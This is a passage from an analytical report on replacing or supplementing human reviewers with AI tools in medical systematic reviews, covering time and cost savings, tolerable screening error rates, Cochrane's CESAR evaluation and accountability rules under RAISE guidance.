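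The usual figure for labour cost per review is $141,194.80, an estimate by Michelson and Reuter that Adam, Abosabie and colleagues (2026) cite in *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*. It appears to be 1.72 years of one scientist's time at $82,090 a year, because the two multiply to exactly that sum. But 1.72 years is about 3,500 working hours, roughly three times what other studies report. Borah and colleagues cite an older study in which specialists at a private company logged a median of 1,110 hours per review. Two simulations described by Nussbaumer-Streit, Ellen and colleagues (2021) in *Resource use during systematic review production varies widely* gave averages of 881 and 1,312 hours.

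Large reviews can cost much more. Lau (2019), in *Systematic review automation thematic series*, puts the cost of a US government review with five questions and about 10,000 records at more than $300,000.

Screening takes up to 20% of the time spent on a review, according to a source that Adam and colleagues cite. In the 881-hour simulation, selecting studies and extracting data together took about half of the time. In the 1,312-hour simulation, administration and planning took the most time, and replacing one reviewer with AI would not reduce that work.

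### Why removing one reviewer does not halve the work

In the earlier example of 5,000 records, suppose a person takes 30 seconds to screen each record and 2 minutes to settle each disagreement. Two people spend 83 hours reading and 16 hours settling their 488 disagreements, about 100 hours in total. A person working with the AI spends 42 hours reading, but the pair's 927 disagreements take 31 hours to settle. The total is 73 hours, a saving of 27%.

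The saving depends heavily on the AI's specificity, because every ineligible record it keeps is likely to become a disagreement. The table holds everything else in the example constant.

| AI's specificity | Disagreements | Hours of human work | Compared with two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 354 | 53 | 46% less |
| 95% | 486 | 58 | 42% less |
| 85% | 927 | 73 | 27% less |
| 70% | 1,588 | 95 | 5% less |
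| 59% | 2,074 | 111 | 11% more |

Each additional percentage point of specificity saves about an hour and a half, and below about 67% specificity the AI adds more time than it saves. If the AI and the human reviewer tended to make the same errors, they would have fewer disagreements to settle, which would save time, but the review would miss more eligible studies.

The saving also depends on the assumed times for reading a record and resolving a conflict. Gartlehner and colleagues cite an estimate equivalent to 60 to 90 seconds per record. At 60 seconds, the saving in the example rises to 38%. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues report that resolving a conflict takes 5 minutes on average, which would reduce the saving to 4% if reading still took 30 seconds. With 60 seconds per record and 5 minutes per conflict, the saving would be 23%.

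A team could avoid adjudication by reading every disputed article in full, but this could take even longer. In the example, the AI would send about 465 more records to full-text screening than a second person would. Retrieving an article takes about 4 minutes, and screening it takes each person up to 5. If two people read each one, the extra articles could take about 109 hours, compared with the 42 hours of abstract reading the AI saved.

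Shemilt, Khan and colleagues (2016), in *Use of cost-effectiveness analysis to compare the efficiency of study identification methods*, modelled a review of medical education and found that reading disputed articles cost less than meeting to discuss their abstracts. This may be the case when both human reviewers have high specificity.

The same model includes a scenario with a larger cut in screening, in which one person using an older text-mining program read less than 40% of the abstracts, instead of two people reading all of them. Total time fell only from 1,089 hours to 572, presumably because two people still screened the full texts. The program would also have lost 5% of the eligible records.

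Even a 27-hour saving from AI is only about 3% of an 881-hour review. AI may save more time on data extraction. The median saving in the 2025 extraction trial was 41 minutes per study, which would be about 68 hours for a review of 100 studies.

### Costs the calculation leaves out

Writing instructions for the AI takes expert time, and the first version may not work. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* (Cassell, Ologunowa and colleagues, 2025) tested ISLaR 2.0, a review platform based on GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers supplied definitions and example passages, but had to revise the instructions because the platform confused studies from non-English-speaking countries with studies published in languages other than English. It still made this mistake twice after they reworded the rule.

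Adam and colleagues' results suggest how much time good instructions can save. They tested 515 prompts on three older models and four reviews, and the average specificity was 37%. With an AI at that specificity, the 5,000-record example would take about 144 hours. The prompts that scored best on a measure that balances precision and sensitivity reached 66%, which would cut the time to about 101 hours, roughly the same as with two human reviewers.

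A team also has to check the AI, learn the software and document what it did. Suppose the instructions for the AI take 6 hours to write and test, training takes 4 and documentation takes 4. A second person then screens 500 records to validate the AI, which takes about 6 hours including disagreements. These guesses add up to 20 hours, which would reduce the saving from 27 hours to 7. With the same 20 hours of extra work, using the AI would save no time on a search of fewer than about 3,700 records. A team that repeats the review or uses the same software again could spread some of this time across several projects.

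The money saved depends on who does the screening. At the $20 an hour that Cao and colleagues assumed in 2024, 27 hours are worth $540. Shemilt and colleagues' figures for double screening imply about £69 an hour, or about £1,900 for the same hours. Software licences and model fees reduce the saving, although Cao and colleagues' estimate of $430 to screen 7,000 articles suggests that model fees need not be large.

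Any savings also have to be weighed against the studies lost. In Shemilt and colleagues' model, two of the human-only methods cost an extra £1,975 to £4,427 for each additional eligible record they kept, compared with the text-mining approach. A team willing to pay that much to keep a record would not want to save £1,900 by using an AI that lost even one more study than a second person would.

### What the measured savings include

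Cassell and colleagues report that ISLaR 2.0 cut screening time by more than 90%. It took 3 seconds per abstract, compared with 66 for a person, and 7 seconds per full text, compared with 81. These figures cover only reading time, so they don't show how much sooner a team would finish. The review had only 160 abstracts, so using ISLaR 2.0 in place of one person to read them would have saved less than three hours.

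The AI made many mistakes, but Cassell and colleagues did not measure how long people would need to correct them. Specificity was 0.59 for abstracts, although this estimate came from only 41 ineligible records. For extraction from text it was 0.42, meaning the AI correctly left 27 fields blank but entered wrong or unsupported values in 37. For tables it was 0.25, and only about half of the AI's entries were right. The researchers, who work for or have collaborated with the drug company Merck and the platform's maker, judged the table extraction not yet adequate for systematic reviews.

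That weakness may already be partly fixed. *AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review of the Economic Burden of Pneumococcal Disease* (Wang, Datta and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a different model, GPT-4o, extracted data from images of tables and scored 95% on a measure that combines precision and recall. This was another test run by developers, and it used only 20 tables and measured accuracy rather than time.

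A 2026 case study in health economics comes closer to testing AI as a replacement for one reviewer. Consultants used Nested Knowledge, a commercial review platform, as one of two abstract screeners in a review of the costs of metastatic pancreatic cancer. After training on 52 records, its classifier screened the other 1,307 and kept 251, of which staff rejected 192. If a person takes 30 seconds to screen an abstract and 2 minutes to check and reject one that the classifier kept, the classifier would save 11 hours of reading and add more than 6 hours of checking. Two human screeners would also have spent time settling disagreements, so the net saving would be somewhat more than 4 hours.

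The consultants did not report how much time the platform's language-model feature saved, only how accurate it was. The feature extracted 73% of data elements correctly, but about a quarter of its cost data were wrong, and the review was about costs. A person therefore had to check every value.

The best independent study of whole reviews found no clear saving. Rose, Meneses‐Echavez and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Improve Evidence Synthesis Production Efficiency*, examined 39 reviews commissioned from the Norwegian Institute of Public Health between August 2020 and January 2023. Reviews that used AI in the way the institute's support team recommended took an average of 667 person-hours, while those without AI took 291. The average calendar time was almost the same, at 27.6 weeks with AI and 28.2 weeks without.

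This doesn't show that AI doubled the work, because teams chose whether to use it, and Rose and colleagues suspect that the reviews without AI were simpler or more urgent. After statistical adjustment, the results were compatible with anything from a 64% reduction in hours to a 38-fold increase. The tools also predated the widespread use of language models.

A team that doesn't trust its AI enough to change how it works will spend time on both methods and lose the savings. In the Norwegian study, some reviewers used software to rank the records, then screened thousands more by hand after relevant studies had stopped appearing. The six reviews that departed from the recommended use averaged 1,158 hours.

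Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues describe a much faster review, which a team completed in 61 person-hours with automation tools. The team screened 1,694 abstracts and included eight publications. However, this was one small review with no comparison group, and the team was experienced, set time aside and met daily. Affengruber, van der Maten and colleagues found few studies that had tested efficiency tools in real workflows.

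### Fewer hours may not mean fewer weeks

If five people spend 881 hours on a review over 67 weeks, each works on it for an average of less than three hours a week. Much of the remaining time goes to other jobs, peer review and waiting for colleagues. In the reviews of animal studies, the median time to publication was almost five months longer than the median time to submission.

Adam and colleagues estimate that AI could save 8.4 to 8.8 weeks. They appear to assume that screening takes up a fifth of a 67-week review and that AI removes about 65% of the records. They overlook that cutting a fifth of the work doesn't necessarily shorten the review by a fifth. Their estimate is also for triage with a sensitivity of 72%, which would discard more than a quarter of the eligible studies before anyone read them.

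Replacing the second reviewer with AI could make screening finish later. Two people can each screen all 5,000 records at the same time and finish in 42 hours. A person paired with AI also needs 42 hours, but someone then has 31 hours of disagreements to settle instead of 16. The team can avoid this delay if a colleague settles disagreements as they arise. AI saves weeks more reliably when a project is waiting for a second reviewer to become available.

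### The harm of delay

A late review can mislead guideline panels because it lacks any trial published after its last search, just as it would lack a trial that a screener wrongly excluded. Cassell and colleagues cite an estimate that 7% of reviews are already out of date when published, meaning that new findings would change their conclusions. Rose and colleagues cite another estimate that about 25% are outdated within two years.

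Review updates often come late, and some questions never get a review. *Deep Neural Network for Reducing the Screening Workload in Systematic Reviews* reports that only a third of Cochrane reviews were updated on time. Jardim and colleagues note that policymakers ask for evidence faster than traditional reviews can supply it. Without a current review, patients may receive a treatment that newer trials have shown to be useless, or miss one that works.

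These harms are a good reason to accept some risk from automation, but a weaker reason to replace one of two screeners. If replacing a screener saves 27 hours per review, an organization would have to do it on about 33 reviews to free the 881 hours needed for one more. Triage could save more time, particularly for updates.

The argument for using the AI is stronger if no second person is available. In the example, adding the AI would take 31 hours longer than one person working alone, but it would recover roughly seven to ten of the 13 eligible studies that person would miss. That is better than waiting indefinitely for a second reviewer.

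### Better uses for the hours saved

A team could spend the 27 hours saved on other tasks instead of finishing the project sooner. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues report that checking reference lists by hand took 8 hours in one study, and contacting 88 authors took nearly 7. Following citations took about an hour, and web searching took at least 8. Together, these tasks would take about 24 hours.

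Wider searches are a particularly good use of the time saved because they can recover studies that both the person and the AI rejected. In the German assessments, they would have recovered most of the studies that single screeners missed. They can also find trials that the original search didn't find, which no screener could have caught.

The main alternative use of this time is careful appraisal. One person takes about 21 minutes to judge a trial with an older version of Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool, so 27 hours would be enough for a second judgment of about 77 trials. In a review with few trials and a thorough search, the time might be better spent rechecking the outcome data, which often contain errors even after two people have extracted them.

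## How many errors are tolerable?

A team that replaces a reviewer with AI has to decide how many errors it will accept in return for the time saved. Three standards are in use. Health technology assessment bodies, which advise health systems on which treatments to pay for, expect AI to perform no worse than two human reviewers. Vembye and colleagues compared AI with the one reviewer it would replace. Respondents to a Cochrane survey supported AI as long as its errors did not affect a review's findings.

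### One AI, three verdicts

In the example of 5,000 records and 100 eligible studies, the AI finds 90 of the studies and the person working with it finds 87. Two such people, with errors correlated at 0.06 as in the crowd trial, would together miss about 2.4 studies. The table applies each standard to the AI.

| Standard | Requirement in the example | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than the person replaced | AI alone finds at least 87 | 90 | Pass |
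| No worse than two people | Person and AI together miss no more than 2.4 | 1.3 if ρ = 0, 4.3 if ρ = 0.3 | Pass or fail |
| No change to the conclusion | Review loses no study that would alter its findings | Depends on which studies it loses | Unknown |

Comparing the AI with one person is the easiest test, because researchers only have to score the AI by itself. But it can favour the wrong AI. An AI that finds 80% of eligible studies would fail, even though it can be a better partner than one that finds 90% if it misses fewer of the studies that the person also misses.

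The two-person standard suits a team that is replacing its second reviewer, but it takes much more data to test. No study can show that two workflows are exactly equal, so researchers who test for "non-inferiority" first choose a margin, the largest loss they would accept. Suppose human pairs and person-AI pairs each find 97.5% of eligible studies, and their misses are unrelated. To have an 80% chance of showing that the AI pairs are less than 2.5 percentage points worse, researchers would need about 600 eligible studies. With a margin of five points, they would need about 150. The 25 Cochrane reviews that Sung and colleagues used had 535 main study reports, so the 2.5-point test would take almost 30 such reviews.

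The third standard is closest to what patients and guideline panels care about, but applying it requires knowing which studies the AI missed, and finding them means doing the full work. "Conclusion" is also hard to define. In *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*, Marshall, Marshall and colleagues (2019) recalculated the main results of 2,512 Cochrane reviews as if the teams had taken shortcuts, such as leaving out small trials. They classed a change of less than 5% in the pooled odds ratio as unimportant and a change of 30% or more as large, and examined statistical significance separately.

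These measures can give different answers. If losing one trial moved an odds ratio from 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.99) to 0.92 (0.83 to 1.02), the change would be unimportant on Marshall and colleagues' scale, but the result would no longer be statistically significant.

### What people say they expect

*Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025) reports the Cochrane survey, which ran online for a month from 3 June 2025. The survey was open to anyone interested in evidence synthesis and AI, and 92 people responded. Typical answers for the sensitivity expected of screening with AI ranged from 85% to 92.5%. Respondents expected 95% accuracy for data extraction and 90% for judging risk of bias. They wanted more accurate screening in systematic reviews than in other kinds of review.

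The figure for extraction is higher than people usually achieve. According to *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026), about 15% of the data items people extract contain errors, most of them minor.

Flemyng acknowledges that some respondents found the questions confusing, including what "precision" and "recall" meant in context. Someone who mixed up the two would have given the share of selected records that should be eligible, which matters much less in screening. The survey's distinction between high and low confidence in a result also confused some people. The 92 respondents were volunteers, so their answers are a rough guide to opinion among people already interested in AI.

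*Performance Metrics for AI in SLRs*, a rapid review of guidance from 2023 to 2025, found no numerical thresholds from health technology assessment bodies, only a growing consensus that AI must have very high sensitivity and be non-inferior to two people. Martin, Simon and Fox presented the review at the May 2026 conference of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care came closest to giving a number. It allows validated classifiers and cites one from Cochrane with 99% sensitivity as an example of an acceptable tool, but it did not make 99% a minimum.

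*Setting the Bar Without a Number*, by Martin, Simon and Fox, updated the search for ISPOR's November 2026 conference and again found no thresholds. Both searches relied on an AI web crawler, which could have missed a document. But Flemyng also writes in *Right tool, right job* that the field has not agreed on what counts as "good enough".

Without an agreed margin, anyone testing a tool can choose a lenient one. *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap* reports a test of language models on two liver disease topics. The passing threshold, set in advance, was 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. The models passed, with sensitivities of 82% to 93%. A model at the bottom of that range would miss more studies than a single volunteer did in the crowd trial.

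Lizheng Shi of Tulane University would put less weight on such results. In AJMC's *Who Gets to Decide the Gold Standard in AI-Systematic Literature Reviews* (2026), Shi argues that a transparent, well-documented process could serve as the gold standard, since people already tolerate some error in all-human reviews. Good documentation would help outsiders find mistakes, but a team can document a poor method thoroughly, so somebody still has to measure how many studies the method misses.

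### Cochrane's platform study

CESAR, the Cochrane study that includes fully automated screening and extraction, tests AI in about 15 reviews that Cochrane teams are updating. Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026), in *Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*, modelled it on the platform trials that tested COVID-19 treatments. Such a trial compares several treatments with one shared control group, and researchers can add or drop treatments without starting again. This design suits AI tools, which may be out of date by the time an ordinary study reports its results.

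CESAR compares dual independent review, the control, with semi-automated and fully automated versions of three tasks: title and abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. Cochrane chose two platforms, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions and kept five others in reserve. It stresses that choosing a tool for the study does not mean endorsing it.

Gartlehner, who leads the study, has a potential conflict of interest because he also works for RTI International, a research organization that bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He discloses this and reports no personal relationship with either company. Setting the rules in advance leaves less room for bias, but people still have to judge how serious each error is.

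Besides accuracy, CESAR measures the total time from starting a task to having a verified result. The researchers run each fully automated task ten times in one day to see whether its sensitivity changes, and they grade errors as major, moderate or inconsequential.

They will then trace how the errors affect the meta-analyses and the certainty-of-evidence ratings, which directly tests the third standard. Gartlehner writes in *What makes Cochrane’s new AI study innovative?* that many people assume AI is acceptable if it leaves the findings unchanged, but that nobody has quantified the risk. Researchers have quantified it for people screening alone, whose missed studies substantially changed the findings in three of the seven screenings Waffenschmidt and colleagues collected.

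The results will be limited because the reviews are a convenience sample, chosen because they were available, and the planned analysis is exploratory and descriptive. Updates may also be easier than new reviews, because the team has already applied its criteria to earlier studies.

Cochrane planned interim analyses for mid-2026. In September, it still expected findings later in the year, and the University for Continuing Education Krems lists 30 November as the project's end date. Neither interim nor final results seem to have appeared by early December.

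### When CESAR stops using a tool

At an interim analysis, the researchers drop a tool if its estimate crosses one boundary or the upper end of the estimate's 95% confidence interval crosses another.

| Measure | Stop if the estimate is | Stop if the upper limit is |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of screening | Below 80% | Below 95% |
| Specificity of full-text screening | Below 50% | Below 60% |

The first boundary is the minimum acceptable performance, and the second is Cochrane's target. If even the most optimistic estimate of a tool's performance falls below the target, the researchers drop the tool as unpromising. They also drop tools that score poorly on a standard usability questionnaire.

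The sensitivity boundaries come from the 2025 survey. According to Gartlehner, three-quarters of users expected sensitivity above the lower boundary, and three-quarters expected it below the higher one. Any confusion among the 92 respondents may therefore have affected both boundaries.

When applied to people, the screening rule is stricter than the one-person standard. CESAR would have dropped the single reviewers in the crowd trial, whose upper limit was 91.2%, and kept the pairs, whose upper limit was 98.8%.

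Published accounts of the extraction boundaries differ. Gartlehner's slides for the National Academies' April webinar, *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026), list 90% and 98% for sensitivity, and 3% and 2.5% for the share of major errors. Flemyng gives 92% and 97% for sensitivity, and 3% and 2% for major errors. Readers can find the exact boundaries in the journal protocol.

The choice between a 2% and a 2.5% limit on major errors could decide whether a tool stays in use. In the 2025 extraction trial, the confidence interval for major errors was 2.2% to 2.8% with AI assistance and 2.4% to 3.1% with people only. If the researchers use the lower, more optimistic end of the interval, both methods would continue under a 2.5% limit and stop under a 2% limit. But both published tables refer to the upper end, and on that reading both methods would stop under either limit. Any rule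 that would stop the human-only method is a demanding test for the method replacing it.

### What 17 out of 20 can show

Suppose a tool finds 17 of 20 eligible studies. Its estimated sensitivity is 85%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 62% to 97%. A tool with a true sensitivity of 62% would find 17 or more of the 20 studies 2.5% of the time, and one with a true sensitivity of 97% would find 17 or fewer 2.5% of the time. The tool stays in CESAR because its estimated sensitivity is above 80% and the upper limit of the interval is above 95%.

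The next table shows the worst result that would keep a tool in the study, assuming the researchers use exact intervals.

| Eligible studies | Fewest the tool can find and continue | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 (80%) | 44% to 97% |
| 20 | 17 (85%) | 62% to 97% |
| 50 | 44 (88%) | 76% to 95.5% |
| 100 | 90 (90%) | 82% to 95.1% |

The rule rarely removes a good tool but often keeps a poor one. With 20 eligible studies, a tool whose true sensitivity is 95% would fail less than 2% of the time, while one whose true sensitivity is 80% would pass 41% of the time. This leniency is reasonable for an interim analysis, because people are doing the same tasks by the conventional method and another round of testing may show whether the tool is good enough.

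Approval requires even the pessimistic end of the interval to be within the margin, as when a drug company has to show that its drug is non-inferior. CESAR calls its 95% boundary a "non-inferiority margin" but compares it with the optimistic end, so passing shows only that a tool has not been ruled out.

To show that a tool's sensitivity is at least 95%, the lower limit would have to reach 95%. If the tool finds all *n* eligible studies, the lower limit *L* is the sensitivity at which a perfect score would happen 2.5% of the time:

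Lⁿ = 0.025, so L = 0.025^(1/n)

If a tool finds 20 out of 20 studies, the lower confidence limit for its sensitivity is only 83%. To raise that limit to 95%, the tool must find 72 out of 72, or 109 out of 110 if it misses one. A tool with a true sensitivity of 98% would have only a 23% chance of finding 72 in a row, so most tools that good would need a larger test.

A team that tests an AI in its own review will therefore seldom be able to show 95% sensitivity. Sung and colleagues' Cochrane reviews, for example, had only about 21 main study reports each. CESAR may not be able to show it either. If 15 updates added five eligible studies each and each tool handled half of them, even a perfect score would give a lower confidence limit of about 91%.

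The calculation also treats every study as an independent test, although misreading one criterion can exclude several studies at once. A set of 72 studies from one review is therefore weaker evidence than 72 from a dozen reviews on different subjects.

Reporting a single figure without an interval makes small tests look better than they are. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that this practice also gives people who evaluate their own systems a reason to check fewer of the discarded documents. A smaller sample is less likely to include a relevant document that the system missed.

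### Why one threshold cannot fit every review

Sensitivity counts every eligible study equally, but some matter far more than others. Suppose a review should include 20 trials of a drug to prevent strokes. Nineteen have 1,000 people in each group, and on average 8% of those on the drug and 10% of those on placebo have a stroke. The other trial has 30 people in each group and finds no benefit. If the AI misses only the small trial, its sensitivity is 95% and the pooled risk ratio is 0.80, the same as with the trial included.

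Now suppose the AI finds the small trial but misses a large one. Only the missed trial and one other recorded any cases of liver failure. The missed trial had nine cases on the drug and one on placebo, and the other had three and two. Together they give a risk ratio of 4.0 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 14.2). Without the missed trial, the risk ratio is 1.5 (0.25 to 9.0), which is compatible with no harm. The AI's sensitivity is still 95%, but a guideline panel would lose most of the evidence that the drug damages the liver.

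The tolerable error rate also depends on the review's purpose. A scoping review describes what researchers have studied and often looks for gaps. Missing a random 10% of studies would hardly change the overall picture of a large field, but it could create false gaps. A topic with three studies would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of disappearing from the review, while a topic with one study would have a 1 in 10 chance. A sensitivity of 90% might therefore be enough to describe a heavily studied field, but not to claim that nobody has studied a question.

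Rapid reviews already trade some reliability for speed. Wagner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2017), in *Trading certainty for speed*, asked 325 guideline developers and health decision-makers how much risk of a wrong answer they would accept to get an answer in three months instead of 18. The median was 10%, and half of the responses were between 5% and 15%. The median fell to 6.5% for a question about preventing heart disease. Responses ranged from 0% to 50%.

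Respondents who only developed guidelines were more cautious than those who only made decisions, with an overall median of 6% compared with 10%. For the treatment and prevention questions, the guideline developers' median was 5%. The survey was about rapid reviews done by people, and respondents might be less forgiving of an AI's mistakes.

Actual rapid reviews may not meet these expectations. *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening* describes nine rapid versions of three Cochrane reviews. Seven would have led to the same conclusion, but the other two, both on a public health topic, no longer had enough information to reach a conclusion. That is a failure rate of 22%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 3% to 60%. The shortened searches may have caused some of the loss of information, so single-reviewer screening was not necessarily responsible.

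Users can limit the damage from a less reliable review by treating it as provisional. In interviews for *Fit for purpose*, people who saw a use for rapid products more often regarded them as "placeholders" that could, for instance, help them decide whether to start a full review or a guideline. Some guideline developers had no use for the most abbreviated products. If a full review follows, it can find a study that the earlier one missed before anyone makes a final recommendation.

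A guideline panel has less chance to correct a mistake once it has published its advice. The sensitivity it needs depends on how many studies could each change the answer on their own. Suppose there are three and screeners miss each one independently. At the crowd trial's 97.5% sensitivity for two people, the chance of missing at least one is 7%, which is within the 10% that decision-makers would accept but above the guideline developers' 5%. At CESAR's target of 95% sensitivity, the chance is 14%. Reducing it to 5% would require a sensitivity of about 98.3%.

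## Who answers for an AI error that reaches a clinical guideline?

Under the rules of Cochrane and its partner organisations, a systematic review's authors are responsible for everything in it, including an AI's mistakes. How well this protects patients depends on whether anyone can find a mistake before a guideline panel relies on the review.

### The path of one missed trial

Suppose a review asks whether a drug prevents pneumonia after surgery, and four trials are eligible. In each of the first three, 20 of 200 patients on the drug and 30 of 200 on placebo develop pneumonia. In the fourth, 90 of 600 patients in each group develop it. The fourth trial's abstract is mainly about length of hospital stay, and it mentions "respiratory complications" but not pneumonia. One person and an AI screen the abstracts independently, and both exclude this trial. Because they agree, nobody adjudicates,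 and the trial is counted among the excluded records.

The table shows the pooled result with and without the missed trial, using a common-effect model.

| | Three trials, as published | All four trials |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio for pneumonia (95% confidence interval) | 0.67 (0.49 to 0.91) | 0.84 (0.68 to 1.03) |
| Change in cases per 1,000 patients | 50 fewer (76 to 14 fewer) | 24 fewer (47 fewer to 4 more) |

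The reviewers then rate the certainty of the evidence, usually with a system called GRADE, which has four levels, from high to very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high and loses levels for faults such as inconsistent results or an imprecise estimate. The results of the three published trials agree exactly, and their interval does not include the value for no effect, so the reviewers might lower the rating by one level for the small number of cases, or not at all. With the fourth trial, the interval would include that value, and the largest trial's result would be inconsistent with the other three. The omission therefore makes the drug look more effective and the evidence look more certain.

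People who use GRADE also consider whether studies might be missing, but they mainly look for unpublished trials. The usual statistical test for this is unreliable with fewer than about ten trials.

The guideline panel weighs 50 fewer cases of pneumonia per 1,000 patients against the drug's side effects and cost, and might recommend the drug for everyone having surgery. If the panel had seen all four trials, it might have recommended the drug only for use in research.

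### Who could notice

| Who | What they usually see | How they could find the missed trial |
|---|---|---|
| Review authors | Every record and every decision | Reference lists, trial registries or rereading exclusions |
| Journal editors | The manuscript, the protocol and a count of excluded abstracts | Questioning how the team tested the AI |
| Peer reviewers | Much the same as the editors | Knowing the trial already |
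| Guideline panel | Pooled results and certainty ratings | A specialist on the panel knowing the trial |
| People commenting on the draft guideline | The draft and the evidence behind it | Having run the trial, or knowing someone who did |

Only the review's authors can see the excluded record. Other readers can notice that the trial is missing only if they know about it from another source, which is more likely for a trial of 1,200 patients than for a small one that recorded a rare harm.

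The last check in the table is formal in some countries. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE, 2014), which writes guidelines for the health service in England, devotes a chapter of its manual to validating drafts and responding to stakeholders' comments. Stakeholders have their own interests, though, so a manufacturer would quickly point out a missing trial that favoured its drug but would have little reason to mention one that found no benefit.

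Outsiders can find a wrong number more easily than a missed trial, because a meta-analysis normally shows each trial's data and a peer reviewer can compare them with the original article. An invented reference is even easier to find, since anyone can look it up. But these errors are caught only if someone checks, and *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* warns that an AI's extraction errors may pass undetected into the pooled results. A missed trial leaves nothing in the finished review to check, so a small number of reported cases would be weak evidence that AI screening errors have rarely affected guidelines.

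Editors and panels may not know that a team used AI. *Evaluating the Methodological Quality of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Systematic Reviews* (Jay, 2026) notes that authors disclose AI use inconsistently. The standard tools for appraising reviews (AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS) and the main reporting checklist (PRISMA 2020) do not cover details such as the model version, the instructions or how people supervised the AI. A panel can use AMSTAR 2 to check whether two reviewers selected the studies, but not to decide whether a person and an AI count as two.

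Jay's planned study will match each AI-assisted review with two reviews that report no AI use and compare their quality, with final analyses due by April 2027. Some of the comparison reviews may have used AI without reporting it, which Jay acknowledges would tend to hide any difference.

These later checks could also become less independent if panels use AI. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a research system in which AI agents search, screen, extract data and help generate recommendations alongside people. Another AI flags warning signs such as screening disagreements, but if every agent rejected the pneumonia trial, there would be no disagreement to flag.

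### What Cochrane and its partners require

Cochrane and JBI issued their current rules jointly with the Campbell Collaboration and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. The *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (2025), by Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, makes authors accountable for a review's content, methods and findings, including the decision to use AI and its effect on the results. Authors may use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the review's rigour or integrity, and they must use it with human oversight.

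Authors must also declare any AI that makes or suggests judgments, such as whether a study is eligible or what its results were. The declaration should give the tool's version, the dates of use, evidence that it works, its limitations and any financial interest the authors have in it. Authors generally don't have to declare AI help with spelling or grammar.

Flemyng and colleagues also suggest using AI as a second "reviewer" in rapid reviews where one person screens the abstracts, citing the crowd trial's estimate that a single reviewer misses 13% of relevant studies. This supports adding an AI to one human reviewer, but not removing one of two.

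The Cochrane Rapid Reviews Methods Group is stricter about supervision. In *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* (2025), Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues tell authors not to fully automate any step and require a person to verify all AI outputs and make the final decisions. They encourage teams to use AI to re-examine abstracts a single reviewer excluded or to act as a secondary reviewer for data extraction. An AI cannot be an author or answer for its errors, so the human authors remain fully accountable.

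The rapid reviews statement also repeats the misleading label from the abstract of Clark and colleagues' review. It describes AI tools' exclusion of eligible studies as "incorrect inclusion decisions". A reader could easily take this to mean that the tools included ineligible studies, which is a less serious mistake.

### What RAISE 3 allows

The joint statement supports RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis), a set of recommendations that more than 30 authors from evidence synthesis organisations helped write. The third RAISE paper, updated in 2026, advises review teams on choosing tools and divides uses of AI into five categories, which Cochrane has reproduced.

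| Category | What a review team may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | Use the output directly, allowing for its limitations | Counting keywords to help build a search |
| Human verification required | Use the output after a person has checked it, typically by reading all of it | Drafting a protocol |
| Requires validation within the review | Use the output if a test in the same review shows that it is good enough | Screening, data extraction |
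| Exploratory and supplementary use | Use the output as a starting point, or in addition to established methods | AI searches for studies |
| Not acceptable for use | Do not rely on the output | Having a language model combine results across studies |

The entry for screening and extraction comes from Thomas and Hair's *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, which calls for validation of any AI use in these tasks. The last two examples come from *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a summary by the software company Nested Knowledge that claims no authority. The company advises users of its own screening and extraction features either to check everything or to validate the AI within the review.

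In the earlier example of 5,000 records, full verification means a person reads all 5,000. Validation might mean people screen 500 and compare their decisions with the AI's. If the results are good enough, they could then let the AI's decisions stand for the other 4,500. If the pneumonia trial was among those 4,500, nobody on the team would have read its abstract.

In her article on choosing AI tools, Flemyng places all tools based on language models under "proceed with mitigations", a category between using a tool freely and rejecting it. The mitigation is either human verification or validation through a study within the review. She also lists reasons to reject a tool, including performance claims that rest only on its developers' own studies. That would currently be a reason to reject otto-SR.

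Flemyng's standard for human oversight is much looser than the rapid reviews group's. She writes that review authors meet the requirement for oversight if they assess a tool properly, show that it will not harm the review and report its use. Under her standard, people have to supervise the choice of method, whereas Gartlehner and colleagues require them to supervise every result.

*Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, by Flemyng and Lenkewitz, gives an example of what the looser version could allow. A team under time pressure is keeping a review of public health measures against the effects of climate change up to date for national policymakers. The AI could make the decisions on titles and abstracts if it performs well enough, the software flags disagreements, and people can audit every decision. Yet the same slides describe AI as "a companion, not a replacement".

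Neither RAISE 3 nor the rapid reviews statement sorts AI use into the four designs, so the next table is an interpretation.

| Design | RAISE 3 | Cochrane rapid reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Triage that discards records | Possible after validation | Not allowed without a person checking |
| Second independent reviewer | Possible after validation or with verification | Allowed where one person would otherwise work alone |
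| Checker | Possible after validation or with verification | Encouraged |
| Sole reviewer for one task | Not clearly ruled out after validation | Not allowed |

RAISE 3 does not override Cochrane's existing rules for full reviews, so a team that used AI to replace one of the two people who screen full texts or extract outcome data would still have to justify departing from those rules. Validating the AI within one review is also weak protection when few studies are eligible.

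### What guideline and assessment bodies accept

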